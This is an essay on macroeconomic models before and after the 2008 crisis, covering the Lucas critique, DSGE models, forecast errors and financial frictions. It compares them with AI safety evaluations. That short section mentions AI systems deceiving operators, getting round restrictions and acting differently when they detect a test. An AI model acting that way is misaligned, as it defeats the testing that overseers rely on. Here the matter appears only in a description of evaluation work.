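# Macroeconomic Modelling After 2008 and Its Lessons for AI Safety Evaluation

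## What do macroeconomic models do, and what do AI safety evaluations do?

A macroeconomic model is a set of equations describing a whole economy, including how much it produces, how many people have work, how fast prices rise and what interest rate the central bank sets. Central banks and finance ministries use these models to make forecasts and to compare policies before adopting one. The first signs of the most damaging financial crisis since the Great Depression of the 1930s appeared in August 2007, and the standard models of the time gave no warning of it. Economists have argued ever since about whether the models should have done so and what to build instead. The field of testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous behaviour is only a few years old. Like economists, its practitioners must predict how a complicated system will behave when conditions change.

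### Forecasting and policy analysis

Macroeconomic models can be used for forecasting or for policy analysis. A forecast estimates where output and inflation will be in a year or two, given the current state of the economy. Policy analysis estimates what would happen under a different policy, such as the central bank targeting the price level instead of the inflation rate. An experiment would best answer the policy question, but nobody can run one on a country. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018) point out in *On DSGE Models* that history is a poor substitute because no two episodes are the same. Analysts therefore eventually need a model to estimate a policy's effects.

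The large models of the 1960s and early 1970s used the same equations to forecast and to compare policies. Teams estimated equations for consumption, investment, wages and so on from past data, mostly one at a time, and then combined them. They ran the system forward to make a forecast, then changed a tax rate or the money supply and ran it again to compare policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), accepted that the forecasts were good but argued that the policy comparisons were worthless.

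Part of Lucas's evidence was how forecasters worked. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and lowered an equation's constant term when its predictions had been too high for several quarters in a row. Lucas thought this was perfectly sensible for forecasting, but it also suggested that the relationships in the equations were drifting. He explained at least some of the drift by arguing that the equations described decisions people made with the future in mind, and that a new policy changes the future they expect.

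His best-known example concerns inflation and output. Suppose each seller sees the price of her own product but learns the general price level only later. When her price rises, she cannot tell whether demand for her product has risen or all prices have. She assumes it is partly both, so she produces somewhat more. Years of unusually high inflation will therefore be years of high output in the data. Suppose, for illustration, that inflation has averaged 2 per cent, and that output was 1 per cent above trend in years when inflation reached 4 per cent. A statistician can fit a good line through those points, and a government may conclude that holding inflation at 4 per cent would keep output 1 per cent above trend permanently. The line would have kept forecasting well if nobody had based policy on it, but output rose in those years because inflation was higher than sellers had expected. Once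 4 per cent is the policy, sellers expect it, and output returns to trend.

The error can also go in the opposite direction, so that the usual method underestimates a policy's effect. Earlier economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. But a firm that knows a credit is temporary has a reason to invest while it lasts. Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, and found that switching it on would raise firms' desired capital stock by about four and a half times as much as the usual method implied. He acknowledged that treating delays more realistically would reduce this figure somewhat.

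The Lucas critique is that relationships estimated under one policy can break down when the policy changes, because people adapt to the new one. Even a good track record gives little reassurance. Lucas wrote that comparisons of policy rules made with models that rely on these relationships were invalid "regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period".

### Models built from choices

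Economists responded to the critique by building models on things that a change of policy doesn't alter. *Modern Macroeconomic Models as Tools for Economic Policy* (2010), an essay by Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, uses investment to explain the reasoning. If the central bank changes how it sets interest rates, the observed relation between investment and interest rates will shift, but people's taste for consuming now rather than later and the technology firms use will stay the same. So the modeller writes down those tastes and technologies, the budgets that households and firms must keep to, and the random shocks that hit them, and works out what everyone would choose.

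The result is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. It is dynamic because households and firms look ahead, stochastic because of the shocks, and general because it covers the whole economy. "Equilibrium" refers to the explicit aims and constraints. In most versions people have rational expectations, meaning they forecast as well as a statistician could with the same information. Their forecasts can still be wrong, but not in a way they could have corrected using that information. Kocherlakota calls the assumption clearly unrealistic and says economists like it because it gives them one simple method for every setting.

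The first such models, in the 1980s, had perfectly flexible prices and one main source of fluctuations, random changes in technology. In these models, a recession is an efficient response to an adverse change, and a government that tries to smooth it does harm. Kocherlakota suspects that limited computing power was much of the reason for this. Researchers could then solve few models except those whose outcome was already the best available to society, and any intervention in such a model makes things worse.

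New Keynesian models kept the method but dropped the assumption that prices are flexible. They give firms some power over their prices, because prices can be sticky only if someone sets them, and they let only a random fraction of firms change prices in any period. This is enough for monetary policy to affect output. If the central bank cuts its interest rate and prices do not adjust at once, the real interest rate (the rate after allowing for expected inflation) falls, people spend more, and firms produce more to meet the demand.

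### The three equations

The simplest New Keynesian model has three equations, shown here in nearly the same form as in Jordi Galí's *The State of New Keynesian Economics* (2018). The subscript t marks the period, and Eₜ means "as people expect it in period t".

Spending and the real interest rate:

xₜ = Eₜxₜ₊₁ − (1/σ)(iₜ − Eₜπₜ₊₁ − rⁿₜ)

Here x is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds the level it would have if all prices were flexible. The central bank's interest rate is i and inflation is π, so i less expected inflation is the real interest rate. The natural rate, rⁿ, is the real rate that would hold with flexible prices. People spend less today when the real rate is above the natural rate, and more when they expect a stronger economy in the future. When σ is large, households are reluctant to shift their spending through time, so interest rates have little effect on current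 spending.

Inflation and expected inflation:

πₜ = βEₜπₜ₊₁ + κxₜ

A firm that may be unable to change its price for a year sets it based on the costs it expects over that year. Inflation today therefore depends on the inflation people expect next period, with a weight β just below one, and on how far output is above or below its potential, with a weight κ that is smaller when prices are stickier.

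The central bank's rule:

iₜ = aπₜ + byₜ + vₜ

The bank raises its rate when inflation or output (y, measured against its normal level) is high, and v stands for any departure from this rule. The equation leaves out the constant. In John Taylor's 1993 version, the rate is 4 per cent when inflation is 2 per cent and output is on trend. It rises 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation and half a point for each per cent of output above trend. The rate has to rise more than one for one with inflation, or very nearly. Otherwise a rise in inflation lowers the real rate, and inflation can rise just because people expect it to.

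A small calculation shows how the three equations interact. It sets σ at 1 and κ at 0.1, keeps Taylor's coefficients, and has the central bank unexpectedly set its rate one point above its rule for a single period. Nobody expects the effects to last, so all the expected terms are zero. Output falls about 0.6 per cent below its natural level, and inflation drops by 0.06 of a point. The interest rate ends up only 0.6 of a point higher because the bank, following its rule, eases as output falls.

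In this model, today's spending depends on tomorrow's expected spending, which depends on the day after's, and so on without limit. Today's output gap therefore depends on the sum of all expected future gaps between the real rate and the natural rate, and distant gaps count as much as near ones. A cut in the real rate that people expect in ten years' time raises output today by as much as the same cut made now. Economists call this the forward guidance puzzle ("forward guidance" means a central bank's promises about future rates). Galí (2026), in *Rethinking the New Keynesian Model*, lists it among the reasons to rewrite the spending equation, though his lectures still begin from the same three equations. Olivier Blanchard (2008), in *The State of Macro*, a largely admiring survey, called the spending and inflation equations "patently false" because the model has no investment, consumers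 do not visibly respond to interest rates in the way it requires, and actual inflation depends more on its own past. The model also has no banks. Blanchard still valued it for lessons about policy that older textbook models could not deliver.

### Making the models fit

A model for a central bank's daily use has to match actual data, and the three-equation version gets the timing wrong. Its households increase their spending immediately after an unexpected interest rate cut, then gradually reduce it. In the United States, the response looks more like a hump. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans (2005), in *Nominal Rigidities and the Dynamic Effects of a Shock to Monetary Policy*, measured it by isolating movements in the US policy rate between 1965 and 1995 that the state of the economy did not explain, and tracking what followed. Output, consumption and investment peaked about a year and a half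 after a surprise cut and returned to their starting levels after about three years. Inflation peaked after about two years.

They then added features until a model could reproduce those paths. In the model, people form habits, so they raise their consumption gradually. Households own the capital and rent it to firms. Changing the pace of investment is costly, so investment also adjusts gradually. Households can run their capital harder when demand rises, which limits the rise in the cost of capital and therefore in prices. Both wages and prices are sticky. Firms borrow to pay their workers, so a lower interest rate directly reduces their costs. Six parameters were chosen to bring the model's responses as close as possible to the measured ones. The model fit well with only modest stickiness: prices lasted about two quarters on average and wages about three. The fit depended mainly on sticky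 wages, and a version with sticky prices alone performed very badly.

The match covered only one of the causes of change in an economy. Christiano and colleagues estimated that surprises in monetary policy accounted for 15 per cent of the uncertainty about output a year ahead and 38 per cent two years ahead, both with wide margins of error.

*Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (2007), by Frank Smets of the European Central Bank and Rafael Wouters of the National Bank of Belgium, fitted a similar model to the full course of seven US data series from 1966 to 2004: output, hours worked, consumption, investment, real wages, prices and the short-term interest rate. The model attributed movements in these series to seven kinds of shock. These included changes in productivity, government spending and monetary policy, as well as a "risk premium" shock, an unexplained gap between the central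 bank's rate and the return that households require on their assets. Financial disturbances could enter the model through that gap, but the model had no mechanism that generated them.

Their method of estimation was Bayesian. The researcher starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and uses the data to adjust it. This helps because macroeconomic data alone are often not enough to distinguish one set of values from another. But the starting ranges also affect the estimates, and Blanchard complained that modellers tended to borrow theirs from earlier papers and that the numbers, when traced back far enough, had little basis in fact.

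The paper was important because it compared its model's forecasts with those of vector autoregressions, the usual benchmark. A vector autoregression is a statistical model with no economic theory that projects each series from the recent past of all the series. Smets and Wouters found that their model forecast about as well as a good Bayesian vector autoregression and better than the standard kind, especially at medium horizons. This seemed to close the split Lucas had opened in 1976 between forecasting and policy analysis. A model built from people's choices, and so at least in principle fit for policy analysis, could now forecast respectably too. But the comparison covered only the post-war period, so it could not test how the model would do in conditions that period had never contained.

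### The Great Moderation

In the second half of that period, from the mid-1980s to 2007, output and inflation in the United States varied much less than before. Economists call these years the Great Moderation. Kocherlakota, who dates it from 1982, counts only two small recessions in it.

Smets and Wouters used their model to study why the economy had become more stable. They estimated it separately on data from 1966–79 and 1984–2004 and found that most of the parameters describing how households and firms behave had hardly changed. The shocks had become smaller, especially those to productivity, firms' profit margins and monetary policy. A central bank can take credit for steadier monetary policy, but smaller productivity shocks look more like luck, which can end without warning.

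Many economists were more optimistic. The Minneapolis Fed's *Modern Macroeconomics in Practice*, published in 2007, argued that recent advances had spread well beyond academia, and cited independent central banks and inflation targets as theory put into practice. By the mid-2000s, many central banks had begun to use New Keynesian models with sticky prices to make forecasts and compare policies. They also used them for conditional forecasts, which assume a future path for something such as interest rates or energy prices. According to Galí, the New Keynesian approach dominated teaching, research and central banks' modelling in August 2007.

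Lucas had made the boldest statement four years earlier, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association on 4 January 2003. He declared that the central problem of preventing depressions "has been solved, for all practical purposes". People usually quote that line alone, but it introduced a calculation about what economists should work on next. Lucas asked how much it would be worth to a consumer, as a share of consumption, to remove all fluctuations in spending around its long-run trend. The answer is half the consumer's risk aversion times the variance of spending around that trend. With American data for 1947 to 2001 and a standard low value for risk aversion, it came to 0.05 per cent. By comparison, ending a steady 10 per cent inflation was worth about 1 per cent of income, and some tax reforms were worth several times that.

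Lucas considered objections, such as that recessions fall mainly on people who lose their jobs, and still estimated the gain from better stabilisation at no more than a tenth of 1 per cent. The weakness of the estimate is its sample, which runs from just after the Second World War to 2001 and contains no depression. The estimate therefore covers ordinary post-war recessions but leaves out depressions, whose prevention Lucas took for granted. When a writer at Time later emailed to ask whether he had updated his views, Lucas answered, "Why don't we wait until the recession/depression actually arrives?"

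In August 2008, a year into the crisis, Blanchard wrote that "the state of macro is good" because macroeconomists, after fighting for too long, had largely agreed on a vision and a method. He knew that others disagreed, and he had organised a conference session partly to check that he was not "totally delusional". He was also sharply critical of parts of the field. Nearly every central bank had a DSGE model or wanted one, and he thought the technology might have advanced faster than economists' ability to use it. Economists added awkward assumptions to make a model fit, and later papers reused them with little discussion. He wrote that the crisis had made it clear that financial institutions matter and that the basic model's treatment of asset prices was inadequate, but he was confident that research would soon catch up. In a footnote he observed that the turmoil in financial markets had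 not yet made economic activity more volatile. In *Convergence?* (Blanchard, 2025), he defends the broad agreement as mostly a good thing, though he has some complaints about it.

### AI safety evaluations

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or tends to. To test what a system can do, evaluators set it tasks such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or giving a novice working help towards a biological weapon. To test what it tends to do, they put it in a situation where it could misbehave, for example by deceiving its operator or getting round a restriction, and record whether it does. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests on their own models. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR also run tests, sometimes on unreleased models.

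The developer uses the evaluation result to decide whether to release the AI system, release it with filters, restrict it to vetted users, tighten the security around it, or hold it back for more training. This decision relies on a forecast, even if nobody involved calls it one. The evaluators have observed the system on a limited set of tasks over days or weeks, but the developer needs to know what it will do over many months with millions of users, with tools and instructions that no evaluator tried. The forecast assumes that the system will behave in use much as it did under test. It is also conditional in the economists' sense, because it takes as given the safeguards and the kinds of user that the evaluators had in mind. The system may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may act differently because of it.

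## How badly did forecasters miss the 2008 recession?

In October 2007, two months after the first signs of the crisis, staff economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.6 per cent in 2008. Estimates available four years later showed that it had shrunk by 3.3 per cent. These figures come from Simon Potter's (2011) review of the bank's own record, *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*. Most private forecasters had done no better.

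Economists made three kinds of mistake in the years around 2008. They failed to see the financial crisis coming. Once they saw it, they underestimated the recession it would cause. They also trusted their central forecasts too much, and so gave a disaster almost no chance of happening.

### The size of the errors

Both growth figures compare the last quarter of 2008 with the last quarter of 2007. Output fell fastest at the end of 2008, so this measure shows a much larger fall than a comparison of the two full years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2011 (advance estimate)* (2011) puts output for 2008 as a whole only 0.3 per cent below that for 2007.

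The New York Fed's staff also badly underestimated unemployment. The rate at the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points higher than they had forecast in April 2008, a month after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns. That difference amounts to more than six million people out of work. The staff's inflation forecasts were about as accurate as usual.

Part of the error in growth forecasts became clear only when statisticians later revised the data. In January 2009 the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2008. It revised the fall to 6.2 per cent a month later and to 8.9 per cent in July 2011. Early estimates are especially unreliable in a recession because some firms close and others stop answering surveys. The bureau also has only two months of data for some items when it makes its first estimate, so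 it has to make assumptions about the third. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real GDP in Annual Revisions to the US National Accounts* found that revisions since 1966 are correlated with the state of the economy.

The July 2011 revision alone changed growth over 2008 from −2.8 to −3.3 per cent, which raised the error in the October 2007 forecast from 5.4 points to 5.9. A year later the bureau reduced its estimate of the total fall in output during the recession from 5.1 to 4.7 per cent, according to ForexLive's *2011 GDP Revised Up To +1.8% From Previous +1.7%*. Potter thought unemployment was probably the better measure, since statisticians hardly revise it. But the forecasters did worse on unemployment than on growth, at least relative to their earlier errors.

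### What the error bands implied

For that comparison, Potter used *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook from Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2007), which collected the errors of public and private forecasters from 1986 to 2006. On that record, an October forecast of the next year's growth should come within 1.3 percentage points of the outcome 70 per cent of the time. For 2008, this gives a range of 1.3 to 3.9 per cent. A similar calculation for the April 2008 unemployment forecast, which also includes the errors of 2007, gives a range of 0.7 points either side of the forecast.

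To see how extreme the outcomes were, suppose that forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. About 70 per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.04 standard deviations of its centre, so dividing the half-width of each band by 1.04 gives the standard deviation:

Growth: 1.3 ÷ 1.04 = 1.25 points, and 5.9 ÷ 1.25 = 4.7 standard deviations.

Unemployment: 0.7 ÷ 1.04 = 0.67 points, and 4.4 ÷ 0.67 = about 6.5 standard deviations.

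An economist who made one growth forecast a year would expect to be that much too optimistic about once in 800,000 years. One who made a yearly unemployment forecast would expect an error as large as the actual one roughly once in 25 billion years.

A faulty growth band is a better explanation of the 2008 error than extreme bad luck. Suppose an economist in 2007 was almost certain that the band was right, and gave only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was badly wrong and that errors this large happen once in 50 years. To update these odds after the event, she multiplies the prior chance of each explanation by the probability of the error under that explanation. For the faulty band, this is 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.00002. For the sound band, it is 0.999 × 0.00000125, or just under 0.00000125. The odds are now about 16 to 1 that the band was wrong. The unemployment error would have convinced her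 far more strongly.

If the band should have been only twice as wide, with a standard deviation for growth of 2.5 points instead of 1.25, an error as bad as that of 2008 would occur about once a century. That is several thousand times as often as the narrower band implies. Such calculations are therefore a poor guide to how rare a disaster is unless someone has good reason to trust the width.

*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes the Federal Reserve's benchmarks as average forecasting errors over the past twenty years. The errors came almost entirely from the Great Moderation, and those 80 quarters included only the period's two mild recessions. The sample therefore provided no evidence of how wrong a forecast could be in a severe recession.

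### Missing the crisis and missing its depth

The New York Fed's economists had studied house prices before the crisis, but work from 2004 and 2005 found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, so the staff played down the risk of a large fall in prices. Potter thought they had asked for too much proof, because policymakers should guard against a crash even when the evidence is well short of convincing. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, had challenged an assumption behind some of this work at a meeting in June 2005. The staff had also done little analysis of new forms of mortgage lending, partly because they assumed that financial markets were efficient.

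Some outsiders did better. Potter wrote that Nouriel Roubini, an economist who distrusted the calm of the Great Moderation, had judged the chance of a very bad outcome more accurately than the bank's staff or most professional forecasters. But some people who predicted a housing crash had got the timing wrong, which was partly why others ignored them. Potter wrote that the bank had learned to listen more carefully to such people even when their short-run forecasts fail.

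David Andolfatto, an economist who commented on Potter's review, thought it unfair to criticize the profession for failing to predict when the crisis would come. Everyone knows that Vesuvius will erupt again and that Naples will suffer, but nobody can say when. In Andolfatto's view, economists can likewise only predict that crises will occur, and then make conditional forecasts of what will happen once one begins. Potter agreed that exact timing is hard to predict, but replied that the conditional forecasts had failed too. Very few economists at government agencies and large banks had predicted so deep a recession, even when they assumed that there would be one.

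The staff made both forecasts described above after the crisis had begun, so the errors mostly concern its consequences, which supports Potter's account. Potter wrote that the staff had understood the risk of a financial crisis since mid-2007 but couldn't fully connect it to output and jobs until 2008. They had given too little weight to feedback between the financial system and the rest of the economy, in which lenders' losses reduce credit, which weakens the economy and causes more losses.

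The staff reported large downside risks throughout, and in April 2008 they appear to have put more weight on a severe downturn than private forecasters did. But they had in mind a mild recession, typical of the Great Moderation. Potter measured a recession's depth by the fall in output over its worst four consecutive quarters. In 2011, that fall looked to have been 5 per cent for the 2008 recession. The staff's calculations did not give a recession that deep more than a 15 per cent chance until November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

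Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, saw this type of calculation and pointed out that the fall in US share prices resembled those in countries that had suffered depressions. Adding evidence from those countries raised the estimated chance to about 50 per cent, without requiring a new theory of banking.

### Did the models do worse than people?

Critics of DSGE models often cited the failure to predict the recession. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, tested whether the models would have forecast worse than people did. For each of three dates, they gave the Smets–Wouters model only the data a forecaster could have had at the time. They then compared its forecasts with the Blue Chip consensus, the average forecast of a panel of usually more than 50 business economists.

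They ran three versions of the model. The standard one used the model's usual seven data series and a survey of long-run inflation expectations. The second added a financial friction, which makes firms pay more to borrow when their own wealth is small compared with the capital they hold. It also used data on the credit spread, measured as the gap between interest rates on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year US government bonds, which widens when lenders fear that firms will default. The third version added to the second the average spread and central bank interest rate for the quarter that had just ended, for which no output figures yet existed.

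The table gives their results as growth per quarter, not at an annual rate.

| Date of forecast | Blue Chip consensus | Standard model | Model with financial frictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 0.5% a quarter or more | barely above zero in early 2008 | slightly lower than the standard model |
| July 2008 | weak growth in 2008, rebound in 2009 | much the same as Blue Chip | about zero in late 2008, no strong rebound |
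| January 2009, for the last quarter of 2008 | about −1.3% | +0.5% | zero; about −1.3% with current spreads |

In October 2007 all the models forecast weaker growth than the business economists did, and they predicted the slowdown of the following months. None came close to forecasting the collapse at the end of 2008, when output fell by about 1.7 per cent in a single quarter, according to the data available in early 2011. That fall was outside the 90 per cent forecast band of every model. By July 2008 it was almost inside the band for the models with financial frictions.

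The accuracy of the January 2009 forecasts depended heavily on the data. Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, so close to the end of the third quarter that it barely affected the quarter's average spread. The standard model contained no financial data that could have revealed the panic, and Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide describe it as being in "la-la land". Adding financial frictions alone helped little, since that version still forecast zero growth. Once the economists also included the fourth-quarter spread, its forecast matched that of the Blue Chip panel, whose members had been able to follow the news.

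That is respectable, but the quarter was already over by 10 January, so the model had used bond-market data to detect a collapse in progress rather than predicted it. Its estimate also looks worse after the July 2011 revision, which put growth at an annual rate of −8.9 per cent, or about −2.3 per cent for the quarter. The model and the panel had both estimated little more than half of that fall.

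The exercise also benefited from hindsight. The data were those of the time, but Del Negro and Schorfheide chose the model in 2012, when everyone knew that credit had been the problem. A forecaster in 2007 probably wouldn't have chosen it on its track record. They found that the standard version, which had no financial frictions, was more accurate on average over the whole period they examined, which began in the early 1990s, and that the ranking reversed only during the crisis. Ng and Wright (2013) offer a partial explanation, which is that recessions that begin in financial markets differ from others, so a model or indicator that works well at some times does poorly at others.

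A broader comparison also gives little evidence that DSGE models were uniquely bad. *The Diversity of Forecasts from Macroeconomic Models of the U.S. Economy* (Wieland and Wolters, 2010) tests six models on five recessions, again using the data available at the time. They include two large DSGE models, an older type of Keynesian model and a vector autoregression. The paper compares their forecasts with the Fed's internal forecasts and with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects forecasts from 30 to 50 people each quarter.

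VoxEU's *Macroeconomic model comparisons and forecast competitions* describes how a similar set of models performed around the failure of Lehman Brothers. Just before Lehman failed, every professional forecaster in the survey missed the downturn, and the models forecast even higher growth than most of the professionals did. In the next quarter the professionals cut their estimates sharply, but both they and the models wrongly forecast that the worst was over. From early 2009 the models predicted the recovery well, and in several cases they beat the professionals at forecasting three quarters ahead. On average the models were somewhat less accurate than the survey's mean forecast, but well within the range of the individual forecasters.

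*How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) examined how good the forecasts were in absolute terms. It found that a standard DSGE model forecast growth and inflation very poorly, and that statistical models and human judgement did equally poorly. Smets and Wouters had shown that their model could compete with a good vector autoregression, but that does not make its forecasts useful if both models forecast poorly.

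### The models' own uncertainty

A DSGE model estimated by Bayesian methods assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes, and these can be checked against events. If the probabilities are sound, a fifth of actual outcomes should fall in each fifth of the forecast distribution. When Del Negro and Schorfheide checked the standard model's growth forecasts, too many outcomes fell in the middle fifth, so the forecast ranges were too wide. They suggested that the size of the model's shocks had been estimated partly from the turbulent years before 1984, while most of the forecasts were for the calm years afterwards.

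Even these wide bands did not cover the end of 2008. In *Challenges for Central Banks' Macro Models* (2016), Jesper Lindé, Frank Smets and Raf Wouters similarly found that the outcome lay outside the predictive range of the standard model, which Smets and Wouters had created. A normal distribution of fixed width was too wide for most of the period and far too narrow for its worst quarter. Adding the turbulent 1970s to the sample, the obvious remedy for the Fed's narrow bands, would not have been enough.

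One alternative to the bell curve is a distribution with fatter tails, in which very large shocks are still rare but more likely. In *Rare Shocks, Great Recessions*, Cúrdia, Del Negro and Greenwald (2013) estimated the Smets–Wouters model with such a distribution on data from 1964 to 2011. They found strong evidence for it over the bell curve, even when they allowed the typical size of shocks to change slowly over time. The result also held when they left out the Great Recession, so economists could have found evidence against the bell curve in data available before 2008.

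## Why did the models leave out the financial system?

A distribution with fatter tails makes a severe recession more likely, but it doesn't explain what causes one. Economists had published explanations long before 2008. *Agency Costs, Collateral, and Business Fluctuations* (Bernanke and Gertler, 1986) described how weak borrowers can deepen a recession or even start one, and Ben Bernanke was chairman of the Federal Reserve when the crisis came. So economists left the theory out of the standard models for reasons other than ignorance.

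### How a fall in asset prices cuts borrowing and spending

A lender can't easily check what a borrower does with the money, and a borrower with little of her own wealth at stake has less reason to be careful. Lenders protect themselves by checking more or charging more, and economists call the resulting expense an agency cost. Bernanke and Gertler showed that when collateral loses value in bad times, agency costs rise, firms invest less and output falls further. A fall in the value of collateral can also start a downturn by itself.

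In 1999 Bernanke, Gertler and Simon Gilchrist put this mechanism, the financial accelerator, into a New Keynesian model. When the price of a firm's assets falls, its debts stay the same, so its net worth (what it owns minus what it owes) falls by a larger percentage. Lenders then charge the firm a bigger premium over the safe interest rate, so it buys less equipment. When many firms do this, the price of equipment drops, which reduces their net worth again.

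Kiyotaki and Moore (1997), in *Credit Cycles*, limited how much firms can borrow instead of raising the price. Their borrowers are farmers, and only the farmer who starts a crop has the skill to finish it. Since he can walk away at any time, lenders never let him owe more than they could get by selling his land:

Rbₜ ≤ qₜ₊₁kₜ

Here b is the farmer's debt, R is one plus the interest rate, k is the amount of land he holds and q is its price.

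Suppose a firm has land worth 100 and debts of 80, and its lenders insist that it pay for a fifth of its land with its own money. A 5 per cent fall in land prices reduces its net worth from 20 to 15. It can now hold land worth only 75, so it has to sell land worth 20, which is more than a fifth of its land. If many firms are in this position, their sales push the price down again. The buyers are firms that can still borrow freely, and in the model they produce less with the land, so total output falls too.

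A firm that sells land this year earns less next year, so it has less net worth and buys less land then as well. Buyers foresee these years of weak demand and pay less for land today, which accounts for most of the fall in its price. In the simplest version of the model, the ratio of this effect to the same-year effect is one divided by the real interest rate, so at a rate of 5 per cent it is 20 times as large. The damage also spreads to healthy industries because they have borrowed against the same kind of land.

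Central bank economists could estimate models of this type before the crisis. Christensen and Dib did so at the Bank of Canada in *The financial accelerator in an estimated New Keynesian model* (2008), which was online by June 2007, more than a year before Lehman Brothers failed.

### Small effects in calm data

Whether the mechanism was large enough to matter was less clear. Kocherlakota (2000), in *Creating Business Cycles Through Credit Constraints*, worked out how much a collateral limit magnifies a loss of income. The farmers in this model grow corn from land and seed, and they can borrow up to the value of their land. Kocherlakota divided the fall in the next season's output by the income lost, and for small losses found that this ratio is about

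α₁(1 − α₁β) / (1 − α₂ − α₁β)

where α₁ is the share of capital (the seed) in production, α₂ is the share of land, and β is the weight people give to next season relative to this one. With β at 0.97, the ratio can approach 33 if land does nearly all the producing. But in the United States capital and land together have a share of roughly 40 per cent, and labour has most of the rest. If capital has 30 per cent and land 10 per cent, an income loss of 100 lowers the next season's output by 35. It would have lowered it by 30 if land had no share and so could not serve as collateral. Falling land prices therefore add very little.

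The paper also showed why, after a long calm period with only small losses, an economist could easily miss the importance of credit limits. A firm with savings or unused credit can absorb a small loss without producing less, and a windfall doesn't make it produce more. Only a loss big enough to exhaust its savings and credit forces it to cut production, and it then takes a long time to recover. Firms that expect occasional losses will also save to stay clear of the limit.

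Christiano and colleagues give small effects like these as one reason why modellers concentrated on other frictions. The other reason was that, before 2008, post-war recessions in the United States and Western Europe had not seemed closely tied to financial trouble. The American savings and loan crisis stayed local, and the stock market falls of 1987 and 2001 had only minor effects on the wider economy.

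Besides Kocherlakota's paper, they cite later work on how much the frictions add. Brzoza-Brzezina and Kolasa found in 2013 that neither the financial accelerator nor a Kiyotaki–Moore borrowing limit made a standard model fit much better, and Lindé, Smets and Wouters found in 2016 that the accelerator had only a modest effect on how the economy responds to shocks. These results came after the crisis, but they suggest that a modeller who had run the tests in 2006 would have found little reason to add a financial friction. Del Negro and Schorfheide's comparison supports this, since the version without frictions forecast more accurately until the crisis.

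If modellers choose between models by keeping only the features that improve the fit, they will discard a feature that matters mainly in a crisis whenever the data contain no crisis.

The data were missing partly because of which countries and years economists chose to count. Japanese land prices crashed in the early 1990s after a long boom, more than 15 years before Lehman Brothers failed. *Collateral Constraints and Land Price Dynamics* (Kunieda and Kuwahara, 2026) found that prices in Tokyo, Osaka and Hyogo moved in a way consistent with binding collateral limits, with a break in the pattern as the crash began. Robert Barro's use of foreign depressions at the New York Fed also shows that economists could look beyond American data.

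### Straight lines instead of curves

Modellers also simplified the mathematics in a way that suited calm periods. The equations of a DSGE model are curved, and before the crisis researchers usually replaced them with straight lines that match the curves near the steady state, the point where the economy settles when nothing disturbs it. Christiano and colleagues give three reasons for this: the approximation was very accurate for shocks of the size that seemed relevant to the post-war United States, it let economists use a large set of existing statistical tools, and computers could not solve and estimate large models with the curves left in.

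A straight line can be very accurate near the steady state and badly wrong further away. Suppose the premium a firm pays to borrow is 40 divided by its net worth, so that a firm with a net worth of 20 pays 2 percentage points. Near that point, each unit of net worth lost adds about 0.1 of a point:

| Net worth | True premium | Straight-line premium |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
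| 19 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 8.0 points | 3.5 points |

An economist who had only ever seen net worth between 19 and 21 would have no reason to doubt the straight line.

In a linear model, doubling a shock exactly doubles its effect, and a good shock has the opposite effect of an equally large bad one. The accelerator can still operate, because lower net worth still raises the cost of borrowing. But a linear model cannot reproduce Kocherlakota's finding that small losses do nothing and large ones do lasting harm. Kocherlakota's estimate of amplification also used a linear approximation, so it is of little use for judging the effect of a loss on the scale of 2008.

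### A bank run after a small loss

In a bank run, a small change can have a huge effect. Christiano and colleagues explain this with an example about shadow banks, based on a model that Gertler and Kiyotaki published in 2015. Shadow banks do much of what banks do, but without deposit insurance or an assured right to borrow from the central bank. They buy long-term assets such as mortgage securities with short-term debt, so they must keep borrowing to repay what falls due.

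| | Before house prices fell | After house prices fell |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at normal prices | 120 | 110 |
| Debt | 100 | 100 |
| Net worth | 20 | 10 |
| Assets in a fire sale | more than 100 | 95 |
| Net worth in a fire sale | above zero | −5 |
| Is a run possible? | no | yes |

Prices are low in a fire sale because every shadow bank is selling at once and the remaining buyers have little experience with the assets. Before house prices fell, the shadow banks could have repaid all their creditors even in a fire sale, so a creditor who expected all the others to refuse new loans would still have had no reason to fear a loss.

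After the fall, the banks are still solvent at normal prices, and if creditors keep lending, nothing happens. But a creditor who expects the others to stop now has good reason to stop too, because the banks would then have to sell all their assets for 95. That would wipe out their net worth, and nobody wants to lend to a bank with no net worth. Creditors therefore bring about whichever outcome they expect. A loss of only 10 made a run possible, but a run would reduce the value of the assets by another 15.

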